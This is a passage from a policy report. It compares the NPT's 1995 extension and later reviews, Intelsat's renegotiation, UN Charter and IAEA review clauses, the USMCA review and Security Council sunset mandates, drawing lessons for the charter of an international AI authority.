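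The argument for permanence exposes a weakness in the argument about leverage. Ending the treaty would have hurt most of the states threatening it at least as much as the nuclear powers, so the threat was not very believable, and the American government seems to have recognised this. The critics could, however, credibly threaten an open and bitter vote. That threat was enough for Egypt to get a resolution with three powerful sponsors, but Egypt could use it only once.

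Parties still had some means of pressure after the treaty became permanent. Article X.1 lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Dhanapala warned that disappointed states might leave even if they did not want nuclear weapons, but so far no other state has left. Withdrawing alone is much harder for a state than voting with dozens of others for a shorter extension.

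If the treaty had been extended for a series of terms under Indonesia's plan, the next decision would have fallen in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic forced the parties to postpone their regular review until August 2022. With automatic renewal, the treaty would have survived the delay. Under South Africa's earlier plan, a majority of the 191 parties would have had to vote for renewal at a time when they could not meet. Most would presumably have voted to continue as soon as they could. But Russia and the United States would probably have had too little trust left to negotiate new promises easily, and Madison's interregnum would have been a real possibility.

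The critics' larger mistake was probably to accept non-binding promises. They gave up the treaty's time limit immediately and permanently, while the nuclear powers were to fulfil their promises over many years. Members of an AI authority could face the same bargain if, for example, its leading states promised to share access to advanced systems in return for an unlimited mandate. Members would be safer if they granted that mandate only after the leading states had shared access.

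### The reviews since 1995

The parties have held eleven review conferences, including the one in 1995, and only four produced an agreed final document on how the treaty was working.

| Year | Agreed final document | Main result or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **1975** | Yes | First review |
| **1980** | No | Disarmament |
| **1985** | Yes | The text recorded a disagreement about a test ban |
| **1990** | No | The test ban |
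| **1995** | No | Disarmament, although the treaty became permanent |
| **2000** | Yes | Thirteen practical steps towards disarmament |
| **2005** | No | The agenda, and the status of earlier promises |
| **2010** | Yes | Twenty-two actions on disarmament |
| **2015** | No | A proposed conference on the Middle East zone |
| **2022** | No | A Ukrainian nuclear power station under Russian occupation |
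| **2026** | No | Iran, among other disputes |

The reviews failed about as often before 1995 as in the fifteen years after it, so it is hard to blame permanence for the failures or to credit the 1995 reforms with much improvement. Even the successes achieved less than they seemed to. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes the steps agreed in 2000 as going further than the promises of 1995. But by 2005 many states were complaining that the nuclear powers had not carried out those steps, and the dispute helped to wreck that year's conference.

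Objections from very few states caused the failures of 2015 and 2022. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over the Middle East conference. In 2022 Russia rejected references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, which it had seized during its invasion of Ukraine. Reviews traditionally proceed by consensus even though their rules allow votes, so a single government can stop a text that nearly all the others support, without fear of losing the treaty.

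### The failure of May 2026

Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the UN, presided over the 2026 conference in New York. Two months earlier, on 28 February, the United States and Israel had begun their second military campaign against Iran in less than eight months. Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that on the first day the American delegation objected at length to Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents. Iran's complaints about the attacks led to sharp exchanges with the United States and Gulf Arab states.

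The main dispute was over the statement in paragraph 15 of the draft that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Flatoff and Kimball report, citing diplomats, that the American delegation insisted on keeping a reference to Iran. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international inspection. On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus. He did not put the text forward for adoption, so no government had to block it formally.

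Other disputes might have blocked the text anyway. Viet had already dropped paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia, apparently because Russia objected. The omissions upset South Korea, Japan and several European states. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed on much else, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the deletions between the first and last drafts. They include the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, the issue that had worried Malaysia and Nigeria in 1995. Supporters of the test ban kept a call for its ratification in the text.

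The conference also failed to reform the review process. The draft would have set aside time at the next conference for states to discuss the nuclear powers' reports on their own progress. On the last day, the United States proposed adopting the section on reviews as a separate decision, and Japan agreed. China objected to picking out one part of a package, and Russia also rejected the idea. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names Iran as a third opponent. The old procedures therefore remain in place, with a preparatory meeting due in 2028 and the next review in 2031.

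No party lost a legal right or gained an obligation because of the failure. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that all commitments under the treaty still applied. The damage to the treaty's credibility is harder to measure. Viet called a third consecutive failure "disastrous", and an American delegate suggested that the review process might have lost its relevance. Chatham House is also worried, but points out that far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than analysts in the 1960s feared. A treaty can evidently achieve much of its purpose for decades even when its reviews fail.

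### Why the extension succeeded and the reviews did not

The 1995 conference allows a fairly direct comparison because the same governments had two tasks in the same four weeks. They had to decide how long the treaty would last, and on 11 May they extended it. They were also supposed to agree on how well it had worked over the previous five years, but they gave up on that the next day.

Besides requiring a decision, the extension needed only a majority, whereas the review needed consensus. The most senior diplomats had also left the disarmament committee to join Dhanapala's small group. The successful extension itself contributed to the review's failure. According to Rauf and Johnson, Britain and France were satisfied with permanence and saw little reason to compromise further, while some non-aligned governments resented the pressure they had been under.

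The voting rule may have mattered as much as the date. If Article X.2 had required unanimity, Syria or Egypt could have held out for Israel's membership, which would have endangered the treaty. Because 90 votes were enough, no single state could block an extension, but the supporters of permanence still made concessions to win over the rest. Requiring a majority of all members to renew an AI authority might have a similar effect, provided that its most powerful members would accept the result.

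Regular reviews could also have more effect without putting the whole authority at risk. A charter could borrow the forced vote from Senator Kennedy's sunset bill and require members to vote on the final draft of each review, which a large majority could adopt. At the 2026 review, such a rule would at least have made every government say publicly whether it accepted the draft.

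## Founding agreements that set a date for their own revision

The conference that made the NPT permanent could not change anything else in the treaty. Founders sometimes go further and promise that members will reconsider the basic rules at a set time, including how many votes each member has. Intelsat, the United Nations, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) all began with such a promise.

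Intelsat is the only case where the promise of revision clearly moved power away from the most powerful member. In 1964 the United States had about 60% of the votes, and an American company managed the satellites. Under the agreements that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the company would soon lose its role as manager. The United States accepted this even though it would have kept its temporary advantages for as long as the talks continued.

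### What the United States gained by promising to renegotiate

The American government wanted a global satellite network quickly. It was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and a network that reached developing countries would be a propaganda victory. Officials also feared that AT&T, which carried almost all of the country's international calls, would build a private network that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress therefore authorized a new private company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other nations.

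European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, but they lacked the technology. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had secured an agreement by August 1964 on terms that favoured it. In return, it promised to negotiate lasting terms later, which it expected to be less favourable.

COMSAT News (1969), the company's newsletter, gave a more neutral reason for starting with interim terms: satellite technology was changing too fast for anyone to foresee everything a long-term agreement should cover. This resembles Koremenos's argument that states need time to learn. But all sides expected the American lead to shrink, and the American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. Meyer's model, in which an end date favours whoever will be stronger when it arrives, probably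 explains the bargain better.

Votes on the committee that governed Intelsat matched each member's share of the investment, which depended on estimates of telephone traffic. The estimates included domestic long-distance calls, such as those between the American mainland and Hawaii, which raised the American share. Forethought gives that share as 60.1% at the start and never less than 50.5%, because later members could hold at most 17% between them. The starting figure is probably a little low, since 83% of 60.1% is only 49.9%, while a starting share of 61% would fit.

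The allies had some protection because, for 14 kinds of decision, including budgets and the choice of satellite, the United States needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the United States needed at least some European votes. On a few urgent matters, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block those decisions indefinitely. The United States could block any decision, although most were unanimous.

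The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) set a timetable for its own replacement. Its committee had to report on lasting arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had to convene a conference within three months, and the parties were to aim for new rules by 1 January 1970. The new rules had to protect members' investments and give every party a chance to influence general policy.

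Under Article XV, the interim agreement stayed in effect until its replacement came into force. So the United States would lose nothing if the parties missed the target date, and they missed it by more than three years.

### Why the American position weakened

By 1969 Intelsat had grown from fewer than 20 members to nearly 70, and the American share had fallen to 53%. European aerospace companies complained that Europe provided 28% of the capital but received less than 4% of the spending. Foreign companies had won 2.3% of the work on the second generation of satellites and 4.6% on the third. European governments had also hoped to learn how to build satellites, but the American authorities often refused to release technical information because the technology was so close to ballistic missile technology.

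France and West Germany began to develop their own satellite, Symphonie, and other Europeans wanted at least the right to set up a regional system. The Office of Telecommunications Management's *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), a White House memo, expressed the fear that regional systems would endanger Intelsat and help a Soviet rival. COMSAT had weakened the case against regional systems by planning a domestic one for the United States, and Europeans replied that their region was just as suitable for a separate system.

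The European threat was real but not very strong. In *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a set of internal American papers, Doyle and Miller (1968) observed that only France actively opposed a single global system, with some Belgian support. Most of the others wanted one but were reluctant to contradict France in public. Europe also still depended on American rockets to launch large satellites.

Even so, Doyle and Miller concluded that a permanent American veto was "not obtainable", because the Europeans and probably others would object too strongly. So they considered what the United States could get for giving up the veto, such as a promise that COMSAT would remain manager for a certain number of years.

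They also looked for a way to give up the veto while losing as little American influence as possible. A smaller American vote would make it harder for the United States to pass its own proposals. A rule that no two members could block a decision would reduce its influence much less, since it could almost certainly find two or more allies on anything important. In the end the United States accepted both kinds of limit. Besides the 40% cap, the new rules for Intelsat's board let a proposal pass if all but three governors supported it, however many votes those three had.

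The rules for the conference were less favourable to the United States than the rules for running the satellites. The United States had more than half of the votes in the organisation, but it would have only one vote among dozens at the conference to rewrite the organisation's rules. Doyle and Miller advised giving each government one vote because the other members would resent weighted voting and treat it as proof that the Americans meant to dominate. The final text would need the support of two-thirds of the delegations.

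Individual holdouts had little power either. The interim agreement did not specify how many members had to accept its replacement. English (1969), in *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II*, concluded that the new arrangements could start even if some members refused to join, provided that those members received a fair financial settlement. But the United States could still have blocked the new agreement, because it could come into force only after acceptance by two-thirds of the interim members, together holding two-thirds of the investment shares.

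### Twenty-seven months of talks

Leonard Marks, who first led the American delegation, thought one conference would be enough, but the conference that met in Washington in February and March 1969 agreed on little except to meet again. Marks said the United States had never used its veto and never would, and a European spokesman asked why, in that case, he wanted it in the agreement. Some observers suspected COMSAT of stalling, because every month of delay kept it on as manager longer.

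Later in 1969 the United States offered to accept less than half the votes, give up its absolute veto and create an assembly in which each country had one vote. It still wanted COMSAT to run the technical side. The Europeans wanted a director general with full authority over management and a large international staff.

The second conference, in early 1970, was deadlocked for two weeks before Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. COMSAT would remain technical manager under contract for six years, after which the organisation would have its own director general. No member would have more than 40% of the votes on the board. The United States accepted quickly, apparently because it feared the Europeans would otherwise abandon Intelsat.

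Further talks settled the details, and in May 1971 the members approved the text by 73 votes to none, with four abstentions. It came into force on 12 February 1973, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation in the later stages, explained the outcome in *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985). He said COMSAT's managers could see that the organisation had to change as more countries joined, and knew that the American share would shrink anyway because other countries' use of the satellites would grow faster than American use. COMSAT's chairman, James McCormack, seemed to take the result as a personal defeat. Washburn had negotiated the agreement and was recalling it 14 years later, so he may have made its acceptance sound more natural than it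 was.

Forethought adds that the United States had wanted control mainly for the early decisions, above all the type of satellite. It got the type it wanted, satellites that stay above one point on the Equator and could serve developing countries with simpler ground stations. By 1970, when it was giving up control, it had already made the organisation's most important choices.

Levy (1975), in *INTELSAT*, attributes the new regime to the interplay of technology and politics. Neither alone would necessarily have been enough. The American share was shrinking, but the interim rules kept it from falling below 50.5%, so ending the American majority required a new agreement.

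### What the United States kept

The new agreement let members set up regional systems but required them to consult Intelsat first. Intelsat's assembly would advise on whether a proposed system would do the organisation significant economic harm. Washburn said that these provisions alone took weeks to negotiate, and that the parties finally made the assembly's findings non-binding.

In practice, the United States could also exert control through satellite launches. In January 1971, Johnson told COMSAT's president in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)* that the American government would not promise in advance to launch a regional satellite unless two-thirds of the assembly supported it. He thought there was "only the remotest possibility" of such a majority if the United States argued that the project would harm Intelsat. The government also hoped that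 Europe would stop developing its own rocket and put the money into the American space programme.

An American rocket launched the first Symphonie satellite in December 1974, after the Europeans agreed not to use it commercially. The restriction helped persuade them to finish their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. The new voting rules therefore gave Europe a say in Intelsat long before it could launch satellites without American help. Similarly, reforming an AI authority's voting rules might achieve little if one member still controlled the supply of chips.

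### The review conference that the United Nations never held

When governments drafted the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945, many smaller states objected to the veto held by the Security Council's five permanent members. The major powers refused to give it up but agreed that members could reconsider the Charter later. Under Article 109(3), if no review conference had taken place within about ten years, the question of holding one would automatically go on the General Assembly's agenda. A majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council, which then had eleven, could call the conference.

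No permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto a conference to review the UN Charter, but each could block its results, because any change to the Charter needs ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members.

The question of whether to hold a conference to review the UN Charter came up on schedule in 1955. In Resolution 992, the General Assembly decided that a conference "shall be held at an appropriate time", stressed the need for favourable international circumstances, and set up a committee of all UN members to propose a time and place. The Security Council agreed in December, although the Soviet Union voted against. The committee never found a suitable moment and has apparently not met since 1967. The UN has never revoked the 1955 decision, so it is still committed in principle to holding the conference.

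Members had more success with narrower changes under the UN Charter's ordinary amendment procedure. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 seats to 15 by adding four seats without a veto, and the change took effect in 1965. In the 1970s the Assembly set up a new committee on the Charter, which still meets but has not led to a review conference.

Several groups now want the promised review conference to take place. In 2023 an advisory board appointed by the UN Secretary-General recommended a review conference on Security Council reform. In September 2024 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil said that his government was considering a proposal for one. In the Pact for the Future, adopted that month, UN members promised to reform the Security Council but did not call a conference. A coalition of civil society groups is also campaigning for a conference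 under Article 109.

The campaigners' best argument is that calling a conference does not require the consent of every permanent member. They hope the permanent members would be embarrassed to refuse a new text that most of the world had agreed on there. But the permanent members have lived with criticism of the veto for 80 years, so embarrassment alone seems unlikely to move them. Opponents worry that reopening the Charter in a period of conflict could weaken rules that governments still accept, such as the ban on aggressive war.

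### Narrow changes at the nuclear agency

The IAEA's founders made a similar promise in Article XVIII of its Statute, which came into force in 1957. The article required the General Conference, where all members have a seat, to put the question of a general review on the agenda of its fifth annual session. A majority of those voting could then have scheduled the review for the following year's session.

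The fifth session took place in 1961, but no general review seems to have been held then or since. Members have instead amended the Statute three times through the ordinary procedure, with effect from 1963, 1973 and 1989. All three amendments concerned membership of the Board of Governors, which runs the agency between sessions. Narrow changes can also stall. In 1999 the members approved an increase in the Board from 35 seats to 43, but 25 years later too few governments had accepted the change for it to take effect.

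No IAEA member has a veto over amendments, which need a two-thirds majority at the General Conference and acceptance by two-thirds of all members. So the veto cannot be the only reason general reviews fail to happen. Like Michigan's voters, governments may prefer a specific change they can read in advance to a review that could reopen everything.

### A refusal to extend the North American trade agreement

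The USMCA, a trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, took effect in July 2020. During the negotiations, the first Trump administration proposed that the agreement end after five years unless all three governments renewed it. Canada and Mexico objected that companies could not plan investments on such a short term. The three governments compromised on a 16-year term with a joint review after six years.

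At that review, the three governments could agree to extend the agreement for another 16 years. If any of them refused, they would review it every year, and they could still agree to extend it at any time before it expired in 2036. Each government can also leave on six months' notice.

The USMCA review took place by video on 1 July 2026, and the United States refused to extend the agreement in its current form. *U.S. leaves USMCA renewal on hold, remains open to Mexico, Canada talks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that President Trump's main complaint was the American trade deficit with Canada and Mexico. The administration also wanted to bring back manufacturing jobs and tighten the rules on how much of a car must come from North America, according to *US declines to extend North American trade deal* (Lawder, 2026).

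The agreement stayed in force after the United States declined to extend it. CBS News' *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico* (2026) notes that it will expire in 2036 unless the countries agree to an extension. Mexico accepted the yearly reviews, and its president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said the review date was "not a deadline". The United States was already negotiating with Mexico but had not started talks with Canada. In August, The Rio Times' *USMCA Trade Deal Review Fails, Key September Talks Loom* (2026) described a round of talks planned for September as decisive.

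The ten years between a refusal to extend the agreement and its expiry greatly reduce the risk of a sudden gap, and an AI authority could use a similar delay. But in North America the review has so far helped the strongest member demand better terms. The United States can refuse every year without immediately losing the agreement, while companies in all three countries have to decide whether to build factories that might lose their tariff advantages in 2036. The Trump administration had also imposed tariffs before the review, so the review date was only one of its means of pressure.

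### Why the results differed

The table applies the comparison from the start of the report to these four promises.

| | Default if nobody agrees | Who must agree | What may change | Who writes the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelsat** | The interim rules continue | Two-thirds of members, with two-thirds of the investment shares | Almost everything, including votes and management | The conference, after a report by the governing committee |
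| **UN Charter** | The Charter continues | For changes, two-thirds of members, including all five permanent members | Everything | Nobody, until members call a conference |
| **IAEA Statute** | The Statute continues | For changes, two-thirds of members | Everything | Any member, with comments from the Board |
| **USMCA** | Yearly reviews, then expiry in 2036 | All three governments | The length of the term, and anything else they negotiate | The governments, with the United States making most of the demands |

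At both Intelsat and the UN, the old rules continued if members failed to agree on new ones, so that default cannot explain why Intelsat changed and the UN did not. The power to block change cannot explain it either, because the United States could have stopped Intelsat's new agreement, just as a permanent member of the Security Council can stop an amendment to the UN Charter.

The Intelsat agreement committed the United States to holding a conference by a set date. Article 109 of the UN Charter and the IAEA Statute only required members to discuss whether to hold a review, so opponents could postpone it without defending the existing rules in detail. Intelsat's governing committee also had to set out the alternatives before the conference began. An AI authority's founders should therefore promise a conference with a date and a draft text, rather than a later decision on whether to hold one.

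The date probably mattered less than what the other members could do if the talks failed. Intelsat's value to the United States depended on countries building ground stations and sending their calls through its satellites, and the Europeans could plausibly take some of that business elsewhere. A country that leaves the UN in protest at the veto loses its voice there and does almost no harm to the permanent members. Mexico and Canada need the American market badly, which makes it harder for them to threaten to leave the USMCA.

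Four cases cannot show which of these differences was decisive. Intelsat had a firm conference date, partners with improving alternatives, and a dominant member that had already made the choices it cared about most. Its work was also largely commercial, so the members could buy out anyone who refused the new terms. The Europeans might have forced a renegotiation even without the 1964 promise. At the UN, the Cold War might have blocked a review even if the Charter had required a conference. These are also prominent organisations, and similar promises in lesser-known treaties may have had different results.

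Intelsat's founders expected the American lead to shrink, and it did. Forethought acknowledges that if American dominance in AI is growing, the United States may be less willing to give up later influence over an AI project in exchange for early control. In that case the other founders would do better to hold the promised conference early, while the United States still depended on them for things it could not easily replace, such as Taiwanese chips or the Dutch machines used to make them.

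## Mandates and limits that lapse unless they are renewed

At Intelsat, the old rules stayed in force while members argued over new ones. Many UN Security Council measures instead end on a set date unless the Council renews them. For decades, the Council has set such dates for peacekeeping forces, sanctions and teams of inspectors. Each of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto a renewal, so any one of them can end such a measure. An AI authority that depended on agreement among a few powerful states would face much the same problem.

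### Why the Council began to set time limits

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto. In 1993 the legal scholar David Caron pointed out that the same rule applies to ending one, so a single permanent member can block the termination of a measure it likes. Caron called this the reverse veto. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015) adds that the difficulty of ending a resolution can make members wary of passing it.

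The sanctions on Iraq showed how long a reverse veto could last. In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council imposed a near-total trade embargo with no end date. After the war, Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction, accept Kuwait's borders and return Kuwaiti property. It also mentioned compliance with "all other relevant resolutions". According to MERIP's *Security Council Conflicts Over Sanctions* (1995), some members took this to include a resolution on Iraq's treatment of its own people, which had no precise test of compliance. Members could therefore disagree about whether Iraq had done enough, and the United States could keep the sanctions in place whatever the others thought.

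By the mid-1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease the embargo, and critics blamed it for severe hardship among ordinary Iraqis. The embargo lasted until May 2003, after an American-led invasion had overthrown the government. Galbraith notes that the reverse veto also preserved the Council's old resolutions on the 1991 Gulf War, which the United States cited in its legal case for the 2003 invasion.

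After this experience, the Council moved away from sanctions without a time limit (Oette, *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq*, 2002). When it imposed sanctions on Liberia in March 2001, for example, it limited some of them to a year and said that any extension would depend partly on whether Liberia had complied. If a measure lapses unless its supporters win a new vote, nobody can preserve it just by vetoing its end.

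Caron had suggested instead that a resolution could include its own termination rule, under which a large majority of the Council could end it and no member would have a veto. This would have prevented any single member from ending a measure or keeping it in force. A time limit only stops a member from keeping a measure in force, because any permanent member can end the measure by vetoing its renewal.

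That risk seemed small when the Council first made wide use of time limits. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), vetoes blocked only ten drafts in the 1990s but 37 between 2015 and 2024. Measures the Council had adopted while its members were cooperating came up for renewal after they had become hostile to one another. The founders of an AI authority would have to choose its default without knowing how well their governments would get on when renewal was due.

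### What usually happens to peacekeeping missions

Most peacekeeping renewals succeed, and many change the mission's tasks. *Introducing the Peacekeeping Mandates (PEMA) Dataset* (Di Salvatore, Lundgren and colleagues, 2022) classifies 365 resolutions on the 27 UN peacekeeping missions in Africa between 1991 and 2017. A resolution was a complete adjustment if it set up a mission or added or dropped at least one of 41 tasks, such as disarming fighters or protecting elections. A minor adjustment changed only how the mission should carry out a task, or whether the Council required the task or just encouraged it, and all other resolutions were simple extensions.

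The mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo went through six phases between 1999 and 2017, or about one every three years. It began as a small liaison team, took on offensive operations in 2004 and started to shrink in 2016. Between phases, the Council mostly extended the mandate with small changes. Governments that meet every year can apparently rewrite a mission without a crisis, though they don't do so every year.

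The missions have little control over these decisions and, like the agencies in the Texas sunset reviews, do not set the agenda. Officials in the UN Secretariat recommend tasks, and one Council member, known as the penholder, normally writes the draft. Oksamytna and Lundgren compared the Secretariat's recommendations with the final mandates of 19 missions between 1998 and 2014 and found that the Council dropped recommended tasks as often as it added tasks of its own.

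Missions can also end when their mandates come up for renewal. Only five of the 27 African missions were still operating at the start of 2026, although several of the others had handed over to a successor in the same country. In many cases the war had ended or the Council thought the work was done, and in others the host government wanted the mission to leave. According to the Stimson Center, when the Council renewed the mission in Mali in June 2022, the government refused to let it move freely to investigate human rights abuses. A year later Mali demanded that the mission withdraw, and the Council closed it.

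If members cannot agree in time, they often extend the old mandate for a few days or months. Security Council Report's *When Does the Security Council use “Technical Rollovers”?* (2021) gives several reasons for these extensions, such as waiting for an expert review or putting pressure on the parties to a conflict. In October 2012, when Hurricane Sandy closed the UN's headquarters, the Council met to briefly extend its authorisation for the African Union force in Somalia a day before it was due to expire. On 11 September 2026 the Council extended its sanctions on Sudan by just four weeks, according to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Resolutions*. Short extensions avoid Madison's interregnum with little downside, but they need the permanent members' consent like any other renewal.

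Russia has benefited both when a mandate lapsed by default and when one continued by default. In June 2009, less than a year after its war in Georgia, it vetoed a two-week extension for the UN observers there, and the mission ended that day. The Security Council set up the Kosovo mission in 1999 to continue unless the Council decides otherwise. The United States and others have wanted to wind it down since Kosovo declared independence in 2008, but Russia opposes that and can veto any resolution to end the mission, so it has carried on.

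Other permanent members have used renewals to pursue unrelated disputes. In 1999 China vetoed an extension of the UN force in Macedonia a few weeks after Macedonia recognised Taiwan. In 2002 the United States vetoed the renewal of the mission in Bosnia because it wanted American peacekeepers protected from the new International Criminal Court. Within two weeks the Council granted a one-year exemption for peacekeepers from countries outside the court, and the mission continued.

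The UN Interim Force in Lebanon is the latest large mission to face closure. The Council created it in 1978 and renewed it for 47 years. Under American pressure, it decided in August 2025 to extend the mandate one last time, until 31 December 2026, and gave the force a further year to withdraw. According to Security Council Report's *March 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the United States has demanded reviews, measures of progress and plans for a mission's future at several recent renewals, and a shortage of money has forced the UN to send home a quarter of its uniformed peacekeepers. These cuts weakened the missions without any vote on their mandates.

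The final mandate of the UN force in Lebanon gave 16 months' notice, so the Lebanese army and other governments could prepare. A charter could require similar notice before an AI authority closed. Such notice would be much safer than an unexpected veto on the last day, although companies could use the time to prepare for larger training runs.

### The investigation of chemical attacks in Syria

Inspectors' mandates have been more vulnerable than peacekeepers', because inspectors' findings can embarrass a permanent member or its allies. In August 2015 the Council unanimously set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty banning such weapons. The OPCW already had a team to establish whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, and the new body was to identify who had used them. It had a one-year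 mandate, which the Council renewed in 2016.

By the autumn of 2017 the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism had blamed Syrian government forces for several chlorine attacks and Islamic State for an attack with mustard agent. It was about to report on the sarin attack of 4 April 2017 in Khan Sheikhoun, which had killed more than 80 people. Its mandate would expire on 17 November.

The United States proposed renewing the mandate for another year and asked for a vote on 24 October, two days before the report came out. Russia, Syria's ally, wanted to wait for the report but lost a vote to adjourn. It then vetoed the renewal, which 11 members supported, according to UN News' *Security Council fails to extend mandate of panel*. When the report came out, it blamed the Syrian government. On 16 November Russia vetoed a second American draft, while a rival text that it supported won only four votes.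 Japan then proposed a 30-day extension to allow more talks, according to Sanders-Zakre's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. Russia vetoed that too, and the investigation closed.

Russia argued that the investigators' methods were unsound and that any further work required major reforms. The first complaint had some merit, because the investigators had not visited Khan Sheikhoun and relied partly on samples collected by others. But by refusing even a 30-day extension, Russia made it harder to negotiate those reforms. The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, said Russia's aim was to defeat the search for accountability.

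In June 2018 the members of the OPCW, none of whom had a veto, voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigation team began work in 2019, and the team's first four reports attributed five attacks to the Syrian air force and one to Islamic State. Syria refused to cooperate. Because the team reported to the OPCW, the UN Security Council no longer had an investigation that it had authorised and whose findings it had promised to consider.

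Nobody had this task when a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. The new team took nearly five years, until January 2023, to identify the Syrian air force as responsible. The old body had reported on Khan Sheikhoun in less than seven months. The gap in mandates explains only part of the delay, since the new team also had less access. Still, governments could restore the function because a second organisation already had the experts, a broad membership and a voting rule that Russia could not block. If the members of an AI authority had concentrated all their inspectors in one body, they might not have such an organisation to turn to.

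### The panel that watched North Korea

The Council's sanctions on North Korea began in 2006 and have no end date. After North Korea's second nuclear test in 2009, the Council created a Panel of Experts to monitor them, whose mandate needed renewal every year. The panel investigated nuclear sites, arms smuggling and, in its last years, 58 suspected cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies, according to CSIS's *Russia's Veto*.

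Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) describes the last negotiations over the panel's mandate. The United States, as penholder, circulated a draft on 26 February 2024. China wanted the panel to produce fewer reports and the Council's sanctions committee, on which China also sat, to endorse them before the Council saw them. Russia proposed a sunset clause under which the sanctions, like the panel, would need renewal every year.

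Most members rejected these proposals, but the Americans made some concessions. In their fifth draft, they offered to make the panel's midterm report confidential and to let the committee report to the Council less often. They also added that the Council was prepared to review the sanctions by 30 April 2025, but they set no expiry date for the sanctions, and Russia was not satisfied. On 28 March Russia vetoed the draft, China abstained and the other 13 members voted for it. The panel closed at the end of April.

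Russia's demand had a reasonable argument behind it. The sanctions placed a heavy burden on North Koreans and had not stopped the nuclear programme, yet a reverse veto could keep them in force indefinitely. However, Russia was also buying North Korean weapons in breach of the sanctions, and the panel had been investigating reports of the purchases. France, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States all linked the veto to the arms trade.

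The United States had a good reason to refuse yearly renewals, because they would have let Russia end the sanctions on its own in 2025. Instead, Russia could remove only the monitoring, which was the one part of the regime with an expiry date. Experience with the US independent counsel law suggests making inspectors permanent even if the authority they inspect is temporary. The Council had done almost the reverse by making the rules permanent and the inspectors temporary.

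Smith's *Russian veto points to 'grim future' for North Korea sanctions enforcement* reports that three former panel members said enforcement would suffer. In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries announced their own monitoring team. The team published its first report, on military cooperation between Russia and North Korea, in May 2025, about a year after the panel closed.

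The new team can publish whatever its members agree on and does not need a yearly vote in the Council. But all eleven members are allies or close partners of the United States. The panel had included experts from China and Russia, and the Council had urged every UN member to answer the panel's questions. Governments that want to trade with North Korea can more easily ignore the new team's findings. The change therefore mainly weakened the monitoring's authority and other governments' cooperation with it, since several of the eleven governments already gathered much of the same intelligence.

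### Sanctions on Iran that a veto could not stop

The Council had devised a way to restore sanctions on Iran without voting for them. In 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions that the Council had imposed since 2006. Some of the other parties feared that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran broke the deal, so Resolution 2231 made the relief conditional, under a procedure known as snapback.

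1. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of an issue that it believed was "significant non-performance". The deal called for it to try a dispute procedure first, lasting up to 35 days.
2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief. If no member had proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
3. If the Council adopted the resolution, the relief continued. If a permanent member vetoed it, or if it won fewer than nine votes, the old sanctions returned at the end of the 30 days.
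4. If nobody had used the procedure by 18 October 2025, Resolution 2231 expired and the old sanctions were gone for good.

A veto could therefore end the relief but could not prevent the sanctions from returning. Galbraith calls this kind of clause a trigger termination, because someone other than the Council can end part of a resolution. She breaks it down into the party that may act, the standard that party must apply and the time before the change takes effect. In this case, any one state in the deal could act if it believed another had failed to comply, and the change would take effect after 30 days.

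The table sets this procedure beside three other ways to end a Council measure.

| How the measure ends | What one permanent member can do alone | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **The Council votes to end it** | Keep it in force | Sanctions on Iraq from 1990 |
| **It expires unless the Council renews it** | End it on the expiry date | The North Korea panel |
| **One state in a deal triggers its end** | End it at any time, if that member belongs to the deal and meets the standard | Relief for Iran |
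| **A large majority votes to end it, without vetoes** | Nothing | Caron's proposal |

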